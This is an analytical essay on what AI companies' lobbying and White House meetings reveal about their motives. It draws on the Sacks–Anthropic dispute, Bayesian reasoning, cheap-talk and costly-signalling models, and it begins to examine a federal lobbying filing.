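# What AI companies' lobbying and government meetings on AI safety reveal about their motives

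## The dispute over why AI companies seek out government

Visitor logs from Joe Biden's White House list Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, 30 times. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Microsoft President Visited White House Dozens Of Times* reports those visits alongside the company's lobbying on artificial intelligence (AI). It quotes Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who thought Microsoft was "happily filling the vacuum to shape policy in its own interests." When Microsoft and other AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, Smith praised the president for "bringing the tech industry together" to work out steps that would make AI safer. A list of names and dates can't settle whether Microsoft was seeking influence, as Denton thought, or engaging responsibly, as Smith saw it.

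IT Pro's *Why is Google meeting with White House staff on a weekly basis?* covers a similar dispute from the Obama years, before the AI boom. The Federal Trade Commission, which had closed an investigation of Google, protested that nobody had offered "a single fact" to connect the company's meetings with that decision. Google's critics suspected ordinary lobbying about search, whereas AI companies say they come to warn officials about their own products.

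Lobbying means trying to influence officials' decisions, usually by talking or writing to them. US law requires only some of it to be reported. The executive branch, which carries out the law, consists of the president, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies. AI safety, as a policy subject, is about preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from people misusing them (for cyberattacks or biological weapons, say) or from the systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. In practice the term can cover more than this. The 2023 commitments also included privacy and harmful bias, so a company can truthfully say that it came to discuss safety without revealing much about what it discussed.

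Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms influence policy to serve themselves at the public's expense. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, describes a version of this charge made by David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's "AI czar". According to Sacks, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, and those rules then eliminate startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the term, arguing that industry has no need to capture these rules because big business created them and has controlled them all along.

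### Why the executive branch

Companies approach the parts of government that make decisions, and Congress has not made most of the decisions on AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington." The executive branch can act without a new statute, and it deals with AI companies in several capacities.

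AI companies seek out government partly because it is a customer. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, a deal to offer Claude across the federal government for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. A supplier with that much government business would meet officials often even if its product were harmless.

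The executive branch also issues orders. Biden signed one in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. A June 2026 order under Trump set up a voluntary review of new models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that in the same month the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide over a cybersecurity risk. According to Smith, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and Anthropic had refused. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. The government published no standard for either decision and has not disclosed who counts as a "trusted partner" for early access, so a company that wants to know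 the rules has to ask officials. Smith thought Washington was right to act on the Fable risk but called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules."

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover a significant share of the enormous cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of official delay shortens that period. So a chief executive who thought the danger was imaginary would still have a financial reason to build relationships with officials at the Commerce Department.

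Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an industry self-regulatory body for AI under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop the proposal, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Any firm that expects to be regulated by such a body has an interest in its design.

### Four explanations

According to the concern explanation, companies engage government because their leaders believe AI is dangerous and want to reduce the danger. The best evidence for it is what those leaders say when nobody has asked them for a policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of systems that their makers grow without fully understanding, and told the public to demand disclosure from companies like his own: "Force us to publish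 details on this." In remarks reported by Angelo (2026), Amodei said that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" and that it made poor marketing.

The strategy explanation holds that AI companies seek out government for commercial gain, through burdens on rivals, lighter rules or contracts. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that unless Anthropic's sales keep accelerating at an extraordinary rate, the company needs the AI industry to remain an effective oligopoly, and that regulation is a way to keep it one. This also offers a reply to Amodei, since a warning that puts off customers could still be profitable if it led to a rule that kept competitors out.

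Companies may also seek out government for the sake of both safety and profit, which is probably what most people who have worked in a large organisation would guess. The two motives combine in a way specific to this industry, because someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that their own firm is the most careful of those building it, will regard the firm's commercial success as a contribution to safety. For that person the motives hardly ever conflict, and most of what they do will fit either one. This explanation is therefore plausible but hard to test, except where safety and profit clearly call for different actions.

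Finally, the government may have asked for the meeting. Elon Musk visited the Biden White House only once in that term's first three years, in September 2023, to discuss AI with senior aides. Fortune (2024) describes the visit as one of many meetings that Biden's staff held with stakeholders. In June 2026, officials clearly initiated the conversation with Anthropic about Fable. When officials make the first contact, the meeting is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the company wanted. It is still some evidence about the company, since a firm can work hard to become the one that officials call.

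### Motive, effect, and whose motive

Much of the public argument conflates companies' motives with the effects of their lobbying, though neither is a reliable guide to the other. Suppose an entirely sincere company offers officials a draft rule because its engineers know more about frontier models than they do. The draft will naturally describe what the company already does, so rivals who work differently will bear most of the cost of complying. The regulator may therefore be captured even though nobody lied.

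It is just as common for rules that favor large companies to benefit the public. Kahn compares AI with the restaurant trade, where large chains probably find compliance easier and have lobbying power that small places lack. The public is still better off with food safety rules than without them, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Proving that Anthropic is sincere or selfish would therefore not settle whether it is engaged in regulatory capture or whether its proposals are good. Some critics sensibly don't wait for proof of its motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that regulation is needed, but does not want the solution left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

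It is also unclear whose motives a company's lobbying reflects, since its founders, investors, lawyers and lobbyists may have different reasons for it. Text for federal AI legislation prepared by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. In a December post, Amodei said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described a much larger role in California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) reports that, in the same post, he said he had personally written several alternative structures for that bill, drafted most of the company's letter to the legislature and telephoned the governor.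 If his account is right, the 2024 letter is good evidence of what Amodei wanted, while the leaked text is evidence of what some of his staff thought the company wanted.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Clark's essay, first given as a speech at a Berkeley conference, set off the best-known round of the dispute. Sacks responded on X on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was hurting startups.

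Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing." The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his defence that Anthropic would have preferred a single national standard, but backed SB 53, a 2025 California law on transparency and whistleblower protection, because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He compared the law to the labels that food, medicine and aircraft carry, and asked why AI should not have them too. In a statement on October 21, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and damaging them "makes no sense for us."

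That is a decent but partial answer to the charge as Sacks worded it. Anthropic's interest in its startup customers, which build products on Claude, differs from its interest in startups that train competing models. A revenue threshold also does not help a large company that gives its models away. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the complaint from such a company's position a few weeks later. After Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out with AI, he told an alarmed senator, in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He was worried about limits on open-source models, which the SB 53 exemption does not address.

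The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling it "one of the good guys" and listing it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely." Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political funding, and Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks. Almost everyone in this exchange had an interest in the outcome. Hoffman said his firm had invested in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. 404 Media called Amodei's statement "clearly designed to calm investors."

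The case that Clark himself is sincere is fairly strong. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from people in the field, including one at OpenAI, who thought the fear in Clark's essay was obviously real. One argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to most people without believing it. Mowshowitz is fiercely partisan in this dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on his judgment. However, Clark's sincerity doesn't establish his company's motives, because he can be afraid of AI while its lobbyists still want what lobbyists usually want.

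The argument resumed in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic" and repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Amodei, who seldom posts on X, replied there that his company tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but blamed the cost of computing, not regulation. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that Amodei supported a body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation.

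Sacks wrote back that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead. Yet only in July he had said that the idea of an industry self-regulatory body had merit. The two men were closer on that idea than their language suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement was about Amodei's intentions and how dangerous AI is. By September, Sacks was saying of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic." CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still describes him as a top Trump adviser.

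When Sacks blamed Anthropic in 2025 for the spread of state bills, Mowshowitz could reply that SB 53 was the only one he remembered the company endorsing outright. In the December 2026 post, Amodei described a much wider campaign. He wrote that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key part in passing a still stronger law in Illinois. The company does now drive state regulation, as Sacks charged, but its motives are as contested as before.

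### The opposite suspicion

Other critics suspect that safety talk helps companies avoid binding rules, because a firm that attends the meetings, signs the pledges and helps design an industry-run body makes a statute look less necessary. The 2023 commitments were voluntary, and so is the 2026 review. Sacks, who has generally opposed regulation, saw merit in a self-regulatory body because he thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, a preference that would worry someone who wants a law with penalties.

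This suspicion and the one Sacks holds are both versions of the strategy explanation, but they predict opposite requests. Sacks's version needs strict rules that rivals can't meet. The avoidance version needs weak rules or none. People have nonetheless read the same conduct both ways. Mowshowitz, arguing against Sacks, noted that Anthropic had demanded substantial weakening of SB 1047 and even then had not endorsed it. Amodei's explanation is that the other large companies hated the bill and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral, so he looked for a version his company could live with. (The governor vetoed it anyway.)

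The leaked federal text revived the question. Its clause on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, was broad enough to alarm people who had thought of Anthropic as an ally. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the company's leaders had always been good at saying reasonable things about safety legislation and that people must now judge them by what they do. Amodei took responsibility for the clause and conceded that his staff had drafted it too broadly. A few days earlier, he had published another appeal to Congress for rules on frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic.

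## Theory: when contact with officials can reveal a motive

A company that fears its own technology has reason to see officials often, and so does a company that wants profitable rules. To judge which motive is at work, an observer has to ask how much more probable the meetings would be under one explanation than under the other. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, combines the ratio with whatever the observer believed beforehand:

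odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability of concern divided by the probability of strategy, so even odds mean 50 percent for each.

Frequent meetings with officials can be weak evidence of a company's motive, as an example with purely illustrative numbers shows. Suppose an observer considers concern and strategy equally likely motives, and thinks a company would meet officials frequently with probability 0.8 if moved by concern and 0.7 if moved by strategy. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so learning that the company holds frequent meetings raises the probability of concern only from 50 to 53 percent. Suppose the observer learns instead that the company has backed a costly binding rule, which has probability 0.5 under concern and 0.1 under strategy. The ratio is then 5, and the probability of concern rises from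 50 to 83 percent.

Backing the rule is much better evidence of concern than holding the meetings, even though a concerned company would back the rule only half the time and would hold the meetings four times out of five. The strength of the evidence depends on how seldom a company with the other motive would do the same. Commentators on both sides tend to point out that some conduct is just what a sincere company (or a greedy one) would do, without considering how likely it would be under the other motive.

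Evidence that can raise a belief must also be able to lower it. If frequent meetings point slightly to concern, infrequent ones must point to strategy, and on the same numbers they would lower the probability of concern to 40 percent. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves the general result that a rational listener's belief after hearing a message, averaged over every message they might hear, equals their belief beforehand. A company's failure to back the costly rule would lower the probability of concern to 36 percent, a smaller change than its support would produce. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives a reason to read such silence leniently. Expensive signals may be incompatible with staying competitive, so a well-meaning developer might be unable to send them.

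Another error is to treat each visit as independent evidence of motive. The Microsoft president visited Biden's White House 30 times. If each visit had the ratio 0.8/0.7, multiplying the 30 ratios together would take even odds to about 55 to 1, or 98 percent, for concern. But the multiplication is valid only if the meetings are independent of each other once the motive is fixed, and they are far from it. A company with a government contract, a Washington office and officials who return its calls will have a second meeting, and a twentieth, whatever its motive. Once the observer has taken into account that the company meets officials frequently, one more meeting has a ratio close to 1. A critic who swapped the two probabilities could make the same mistake with the same log and reach 55 to 1 for strategy.

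Two observers can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. After the company backs the costly rule, an observer who began with a 10 percent probability that its motive was concern moves to 36 percent, and one who began at 90 percent moves to 98. They might also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If a strategic company would back the rule with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1, the ratio falls from 5 to 2, and an observer who began at even odds reaches only 67 percent. Economists and political scientists have in effect studied this second disagreement for decades, by asking when a self-interested party would behave exactly as a sincere one does.

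### What free talk can convey

Most of what a company tells an official is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that saying it has no direct consequence for the company and commits it to nothing. Little starts by asking why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to influence them. If a company profits from strict rules however dangerous AI turns out to be, it would give an alarming briefing whether or not it had found anything alarming. An official who understood this would ignore the briefing. Little proves that no message persuades a rational receiver when the sender always wants more of one action and can say anything without direct consequence. The proof also covers a company that always wants weaker rules and so always reassures officials.

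The interests of companies and officials usually overlap to some degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between two parties whose interests partly overlap. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, never exactly what it knows. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more ranges there can be.

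Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and it is easy to apply to AI. Danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The company knows the number, but the official does not. The official wants the strictness of the rule to equal the danger, while the company wants it to equal the danger plus some amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and its own ideal, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

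Exact reports can't survive in this setting. If b is 0.1 and the official believes whatever the company reports, a company that has found a danger of 0.5 will report 0.6 and get the rule it wants. The official will learn to subtract 0.1, the company will learn to add more, and soon the numbers mean nothing. A coarser language can survive, with one message for "low" danger, one for "high", and a dividing line c between them. On hearing "low", the official sets the rule at the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", the official sets it at (1 + c)/2. A company whose danger lies exactly on the line must like these two rules equally, because otherwise companies just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal rule, c + b, therefore has to be halfway between them, which gives

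c = 1/2 − 2b

When b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3. The official sets a rule of 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one, and a company on the line wants 0.4, halfway between. A third message would be possible only if b were below 1/12, or about 0.083. As b grows, the line moves down until it reaches 0 at b = 0.25, and from that point on the company's messages convey no information.

With b at 0.1, even these two coarse messages cut the official's expected loss by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing. If the company wants stricter rules than the official does, "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide and "high" to a range 0.7 wide, so its reassurances are more informative than its warnings. If it wants laxer rules by the same amount, the boundary between the messages moves to 0.7, and its warnings become the more informative ones. Officials would therefore be right to take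 special notice when a developer that normally opposes regulation tells them it is worried.

The official learns about danger from the company's message, but not about the company's motive. In the model, the official already knows b, and b can have either source. A company might want rules stricter by 0.1 because its leaders worry more than the official does, or because strict rules would hurt its competitors, and it would send the same message in both cases. Over time, though, a concerned company's ideal rule should change with the evidence about danger, whereas a company that wants strict rules for commercial reasons may want them regardless. An observer could therefore look for whether a company that warns officials ever tells them later that some danger was smaller than it had feared.

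Wolitzky also covers settings in which talk is more informative. In one, a seller offers two goods and cares only about making a sale. The buyer learns nothing from a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains equally from selling either. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. By the same reasoning, a company that always wants officials to worry more could still be credible about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons should worry them first, provided it doesn't sell a defence against one of them. Officials can also learn more by consulting several companies. If all the companies know the truth, contradictory reports show that at least one has misreported it, and the prospect of a rule they all dislike can keep them honest.

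Officials can also insist on evidence they can check themselves, another route to persuasion that Little lists. A test result that government staff can reproduce should convince them whatever the company's motive. They therefore learn little about that motive from the company's decision to share the result, unless a self-interested company would have preferred to keep it quiet.

### Trust over repeated meetings

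Companies and officials meet many times, so officials can compare early briefings with what happens later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. An informant with hostile motives can become credible in the same way, however, and Sobel identified situations in which such an informant gains by using that reputation to deceive.

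Suppose a company moved by strategy gives officials ten honest briefings on minor questions, each time giving up an advantage of 1 that it could have gained by shading the truth. The trust it earns then lets it mislead officials about a decision worth 50, for a net gain of 40. A concerned company would have given the same ten briefings. After ten meetings, the officials know that the company's information has been good but very little about its motive, because the two kinds of company behave differently only at the decision worth 50. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study reputation's role in managing and exploiting a source of secret intelligence, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind. A long record of helpfulness on small matters should therefore weigh less than conduct on one large matter where honesty meant giving up a large advantage.

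Concern for its reputation can also keep a selfish party honest indefinitely. Sartori, in *The Might of the Pen* (2003), treats diplomacy as cheap talk among states that expect to keep dealing with each other with no fixed end. If others catch a state bluffing, they believe it less next time, so states often do better by telling the truth. A company that expects to need officials' trust for decades has a similar incentive. This is good for the officials, but it makes the company's motive harder to infer, because a well-run, entirely selfish company would also be candid.

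Whether a company honors trust or exploits it depends partly on whether the company expects to stop needing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem between governments. It considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise made now would have to hold in a future where the US was far stronger, and an aggressive government could feign restraint until then. A government's aims can also change, because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things.

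Both difficulties also apply to companies, on a smaller scale. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill today may need it much less once it is richer and the government relies on its products. Its founders may be entirely sincere now, but a later board, or the same founders with more to lose, may decide how to use the trust they built. Correctly identifying the motive behind a meeting in 2023 therefore tells an observer less than it seems about the company's motive in 2026.

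### Paying to be heard

Lobbying usually costs money, and officials can learn something from a company's willingness to spend it. *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) models a group that knows something an official does not and must pay to send a message. In an AI example, a company wants a safety rule whether or not a certain danger is real, while the official wants the rule only if the danger is real. Suppose the rule is worth 10 to the company if the danger is real, because an accident would damage its own market, and 4 if it is not. A campaign that costs 6 is then worthwhile only if the danger is real, so an official who sees one can safely adopt the rule. If a campaign costs 12, the company never runs one, and the official learns nothing about the danger.

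Suppose instead that a campaign costs only 2. The company would like to run it in both cases, but if it always did so, the official would learn nothing from the campaign and would ignore it. Say the official initially puts the danger at 25 percent and is willing to adopt the rule only at 50 percent or more. In equilibrium, the company always campaigns when the danger is real and campaigns one time in three when it is not, and the official adopts the rule after half of the campaigns. Seeing a campaign raises the official's estimate from 25 to 50 percent, which is useful information even though half of the campaigns are about a danger that doesn't exist.

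The spending in this example is a signal because the rule is worth more to the company in one case than in the other. It shows how much the rule is worth to the company, but not why. A company that stood to gain 10 because the rule would remove a competitor would pay for the same campaign.

Spending a small sum reveals little more than talk alone could. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* studies senders who can both talk at no cost and visibly waste money. As the amount they can waste shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the most informative one that talk alone could have produced (given a standard technical condition). A few million dollars spent on lobbyists is close to costless talk for a developer with billions in revenue.

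### Four kinds of cost

A signal can separate concern from strategy only if a company with one motive would accept its cost more readily than a company with the other. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes four kinds of costly signal from international relations research and applies them to AI. The four kinds come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), which sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the final amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

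A company ties its hands by making a promise that will hurt it only if broken. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. The harm has to outweigh whatever the company would gain by breaking its word, and somebody has to notice the breach, so a pledge that no outsider can verify hardly binds the company.

The sender cannot recover sunk costs once it has paid them, whatever happens next. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements for AI. Instalment costs fall due in the future, also whether or not the sender keeps its word. Examples are continuing work to verify AI systems or to account for the chips in data centres. Observers may doubt a commitment based on instalment costs because the sender might stop paying them. Quek notes that such a commitment may need tied hands to support it, such as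 a contract with penalties.

Reducible costs are those the sender bears at the start but can recover later by following through. Quek suggests that a student who takes graduate courses early is more believable about wanting a doctorate, because part of the work is already done. CSET's examples include investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

Real actions often combine several types of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, which is a sunk cost to build and an instalment cost to maintain. Similarly, a company's safety laboratory would involve a sunk cost for the building and instalment costs for salaries, and the company would recover part of the total if the research improved a product. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. For example, a company that delays a model because it has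 run short of computing power may unintentionally look cautious.

### How people respond to costly signals

Even a signal that separates motives in theory is of little use if officials misread it. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three experiments in which some players were randomly given a strong resolve to carry out a threat. Those players were more likely to sink costs to show their resolve, as theory predicts, but the players who received these signals did not back down as the senders expected.

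Quek's later experiments suggest a reason. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Each saw one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The average ratings were as follows.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on keeping its word? | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
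|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk costs made threats no more credible than no costs did. Threats with low tied-hands or instalment costs were slightly less credible than costless ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. High costs clearly raised credibility for every type except instalments, where the gain was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. The sunk costs in the 2016 experiments were also low, at 2 on the same scale, so receivers then may have been unimpressed by the small amount rather than by sunk costs as such.

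Comparisons down the columns are riskier because the question's wording evidently affected the scores a good deal. A threat that cost nothing scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how the question described the cost.

Experienced politicians seem to respond to these signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli Knesset and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected their judgments of resolve. How credible the leaders found a signal varied with their foreign policy leanings, not with their military or political experience. If AI policy is similar, two equally experienced officials could judge the same sacrifice by a company differently.

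All of these participants were judging whether a country would do what it threatened. Observers of AI companies often want to know why a company acts, and the best signals of whether it will follow through can be poor signals of its motive. Reducible costs probably convinced people because the sender recovers its money by following through, as Quek conjectures. But a purely commercial company would also be happy to pay a cost it expects to recover. If research makes a model easier to interpret, and therefore easier to sell to banks and hospitals, the company will probably continue it, but the research is only weak evidence that the company cares about safety. Spending with no commercial return reveals more about motive, but people seem to ignore it when the amounts are modest.

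### Commercial reasons to ask for regulation

The observer's estimate rose to 83 percent after the company backed a costly binding rule. This assumes that a company acting strategically would rarely back such a rule, but there are at least three well-known reasons why it might.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle (1983) described how Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers didn't need to argue for it in public. In AI, the Baptists could be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers could be developers who want protection from competition. A single company may well employ both. Yandle's account suggests that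 a bootlegger who has to speak in public will borrow the Baptists' arguments, so a company's talk about safety does not help distinguish the two motives.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $2 to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $5 to its rivals' cost, and the market price rises by $4. The large developer now earns $2 more per customer and gains overall unless it loses too many customers. It could still truthfully say that it had accepted a new cost. So accepting a cost is evidence of concern only if the rule leaves the company worse off after counting its effect on competitors.

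Fixed costs are especially likely to give large companies an advantage over smaller ones. A compulsory safety audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 20 percent if it earns $50 million. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does, removes the advantage over startups, but the rule may still hurt large rivals whose methods fit it less well.

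The third reason is preemption. Imagine that ten states each have an AI law that costs a developer 3 a year to obey, and Congress is considering a national law that would cost 10 and override them all. The developer could campaign sincerely and publicly for binding federal regulation that would cut its compliance costs from 30 a year to 10. A company concerned about safety might also want a national law, since it would cover the whole country and could be stricter than anything a state has passed. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether the company would accept a national law weaker than the state laws it replaced. That also depends on which laws the states would have gone on to pass, which nobody knows.

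If a rule would displace stricter ones or fall mainly on competitors, a company motivated by strategy might support it with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1. Support for the rule would then lower the probability that a company is motivated by concern about safety from 50 to 45 percent.

The strength of this evidence also depends on which commercial motive the observer suspects. Suppose a company concerned about safety would back a strict new rule with probability 0.5, and one that wanted to avoid regulation would back it with probability 0.05. Support would then favor concern over avoidance by ten to one, but it would not be evidence against a wish to burden rivals. If critics say a company is seeking profit whether it requests strict rules or weak ones, no request could refute them. To test the claim, they would have to say beforehand which kind of rule would serve the company and why.

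### Help for officials who already agree

In the models of cheap talk and paid campaigns, a meeting is an attempt to change somebody's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that much lobbying has a different purpose. Lobbyists spend a lot of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if the aim is persuasion. Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators have many goals and too little staff time. A lobbyist who brings policy analysis, political intelligence and draft text makes one of those goals easier to pursue, so the legislator works on it more.

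Their theory was about Congress, but it plausibly extends to agencies, which have many duties and few specialists in frontier models. An official who already wants better tests for dangerous capabilities may invite a company's engineers in every week to help design them. The visitor logs would show frequent access, even though the company had not changed the official's mind about anything. The company could still have considerable influence, because an office with enough staff for only one of two projects will probably choose the one for which a company supplies free expertise and delay the other.

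On this account, an observer should look at which officials a company chooses to help and with what. A company gives better evidence that it cares about safety when it helps officials who want to test its products more rigorously than when it helps officials who want to buy them. The evidence is weaker when an official sincerely wants a safety rule that would also be profitable for the company, because the company would offer its engineers' help whether its motive was safety or profit.

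### What concern and strategy predict

The table below shows what each explanation predicts. Where the predictions are the same, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even a large amount of evidence should barely change an observer's view. Where they differ, the differences are only tendencies. For example, a concerned company may soften its position in private because it thinks only a weaker bill can pass, as Amodei says Anthropic did over SB 1047, and a company moved by strategy may miscalculate and accept a real loss. "Strategy" in the table covers both the wish to burden rivals and the wish to avoid rules, and the entries note where the predictions for these two differ.

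| | Evidence | Concern predicts | Strategy predicts | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Frequent meetings about safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content | General warnings about AI | Yes | Yes if the company wants to burden rivals; reassurance if it wants to avoid rules | Partly |
| Content | The rules it requests | Rules aimed at the worst dangers, including those from its own models | Rules that fall hardest on rivals, or weak rules | No |
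| Content | One national law in place of state laws | Support if the national law is at least as strict | Support even if it is weaker | Only if the national law is strict |
| Timing | More contact when a rule or contract is pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | Prompt, voluntary disclosure of a newly found danger, with no decision pending | Yes, even if it delays a product | Only if disclosure brings an advantage | No |
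| Consistency | Accurate briefings on minor matters | Yes | Yes, to build or keep trust | Yes |
| Consistency | Public statements compared with private drafts | Much the same, apart from compromises to get a law passed | Private drafts favour the company more | No |
| Consistency | Changes of position over the years | Follow the evidence about danger | Follow the company's market position | No |
| Accepted cost | Lobbying expenses that are small for the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
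| Accepted cost | Safety work that also helps to sell products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted cost | A large loss that it cannot recover and its rivals do not share | Sometimes | Rarely | No |

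## What lobbying filings show

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires companies that lobby the US federal government to report their lobbying every quarter, and Congress publishes the reports. No other US record covers companies' contacts with officials so regularly, but the reports contain very little about what a company asked for or what it gave up.

### One filing, field by field

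Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers April to June, when the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. Anthony Cimino, one of its in-house lobbyists, signed the report on July 20.

The first substantive field in a lobbying filing is the amount spent, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. This total covers everything from export controls to health care, with no breakdown by issue.

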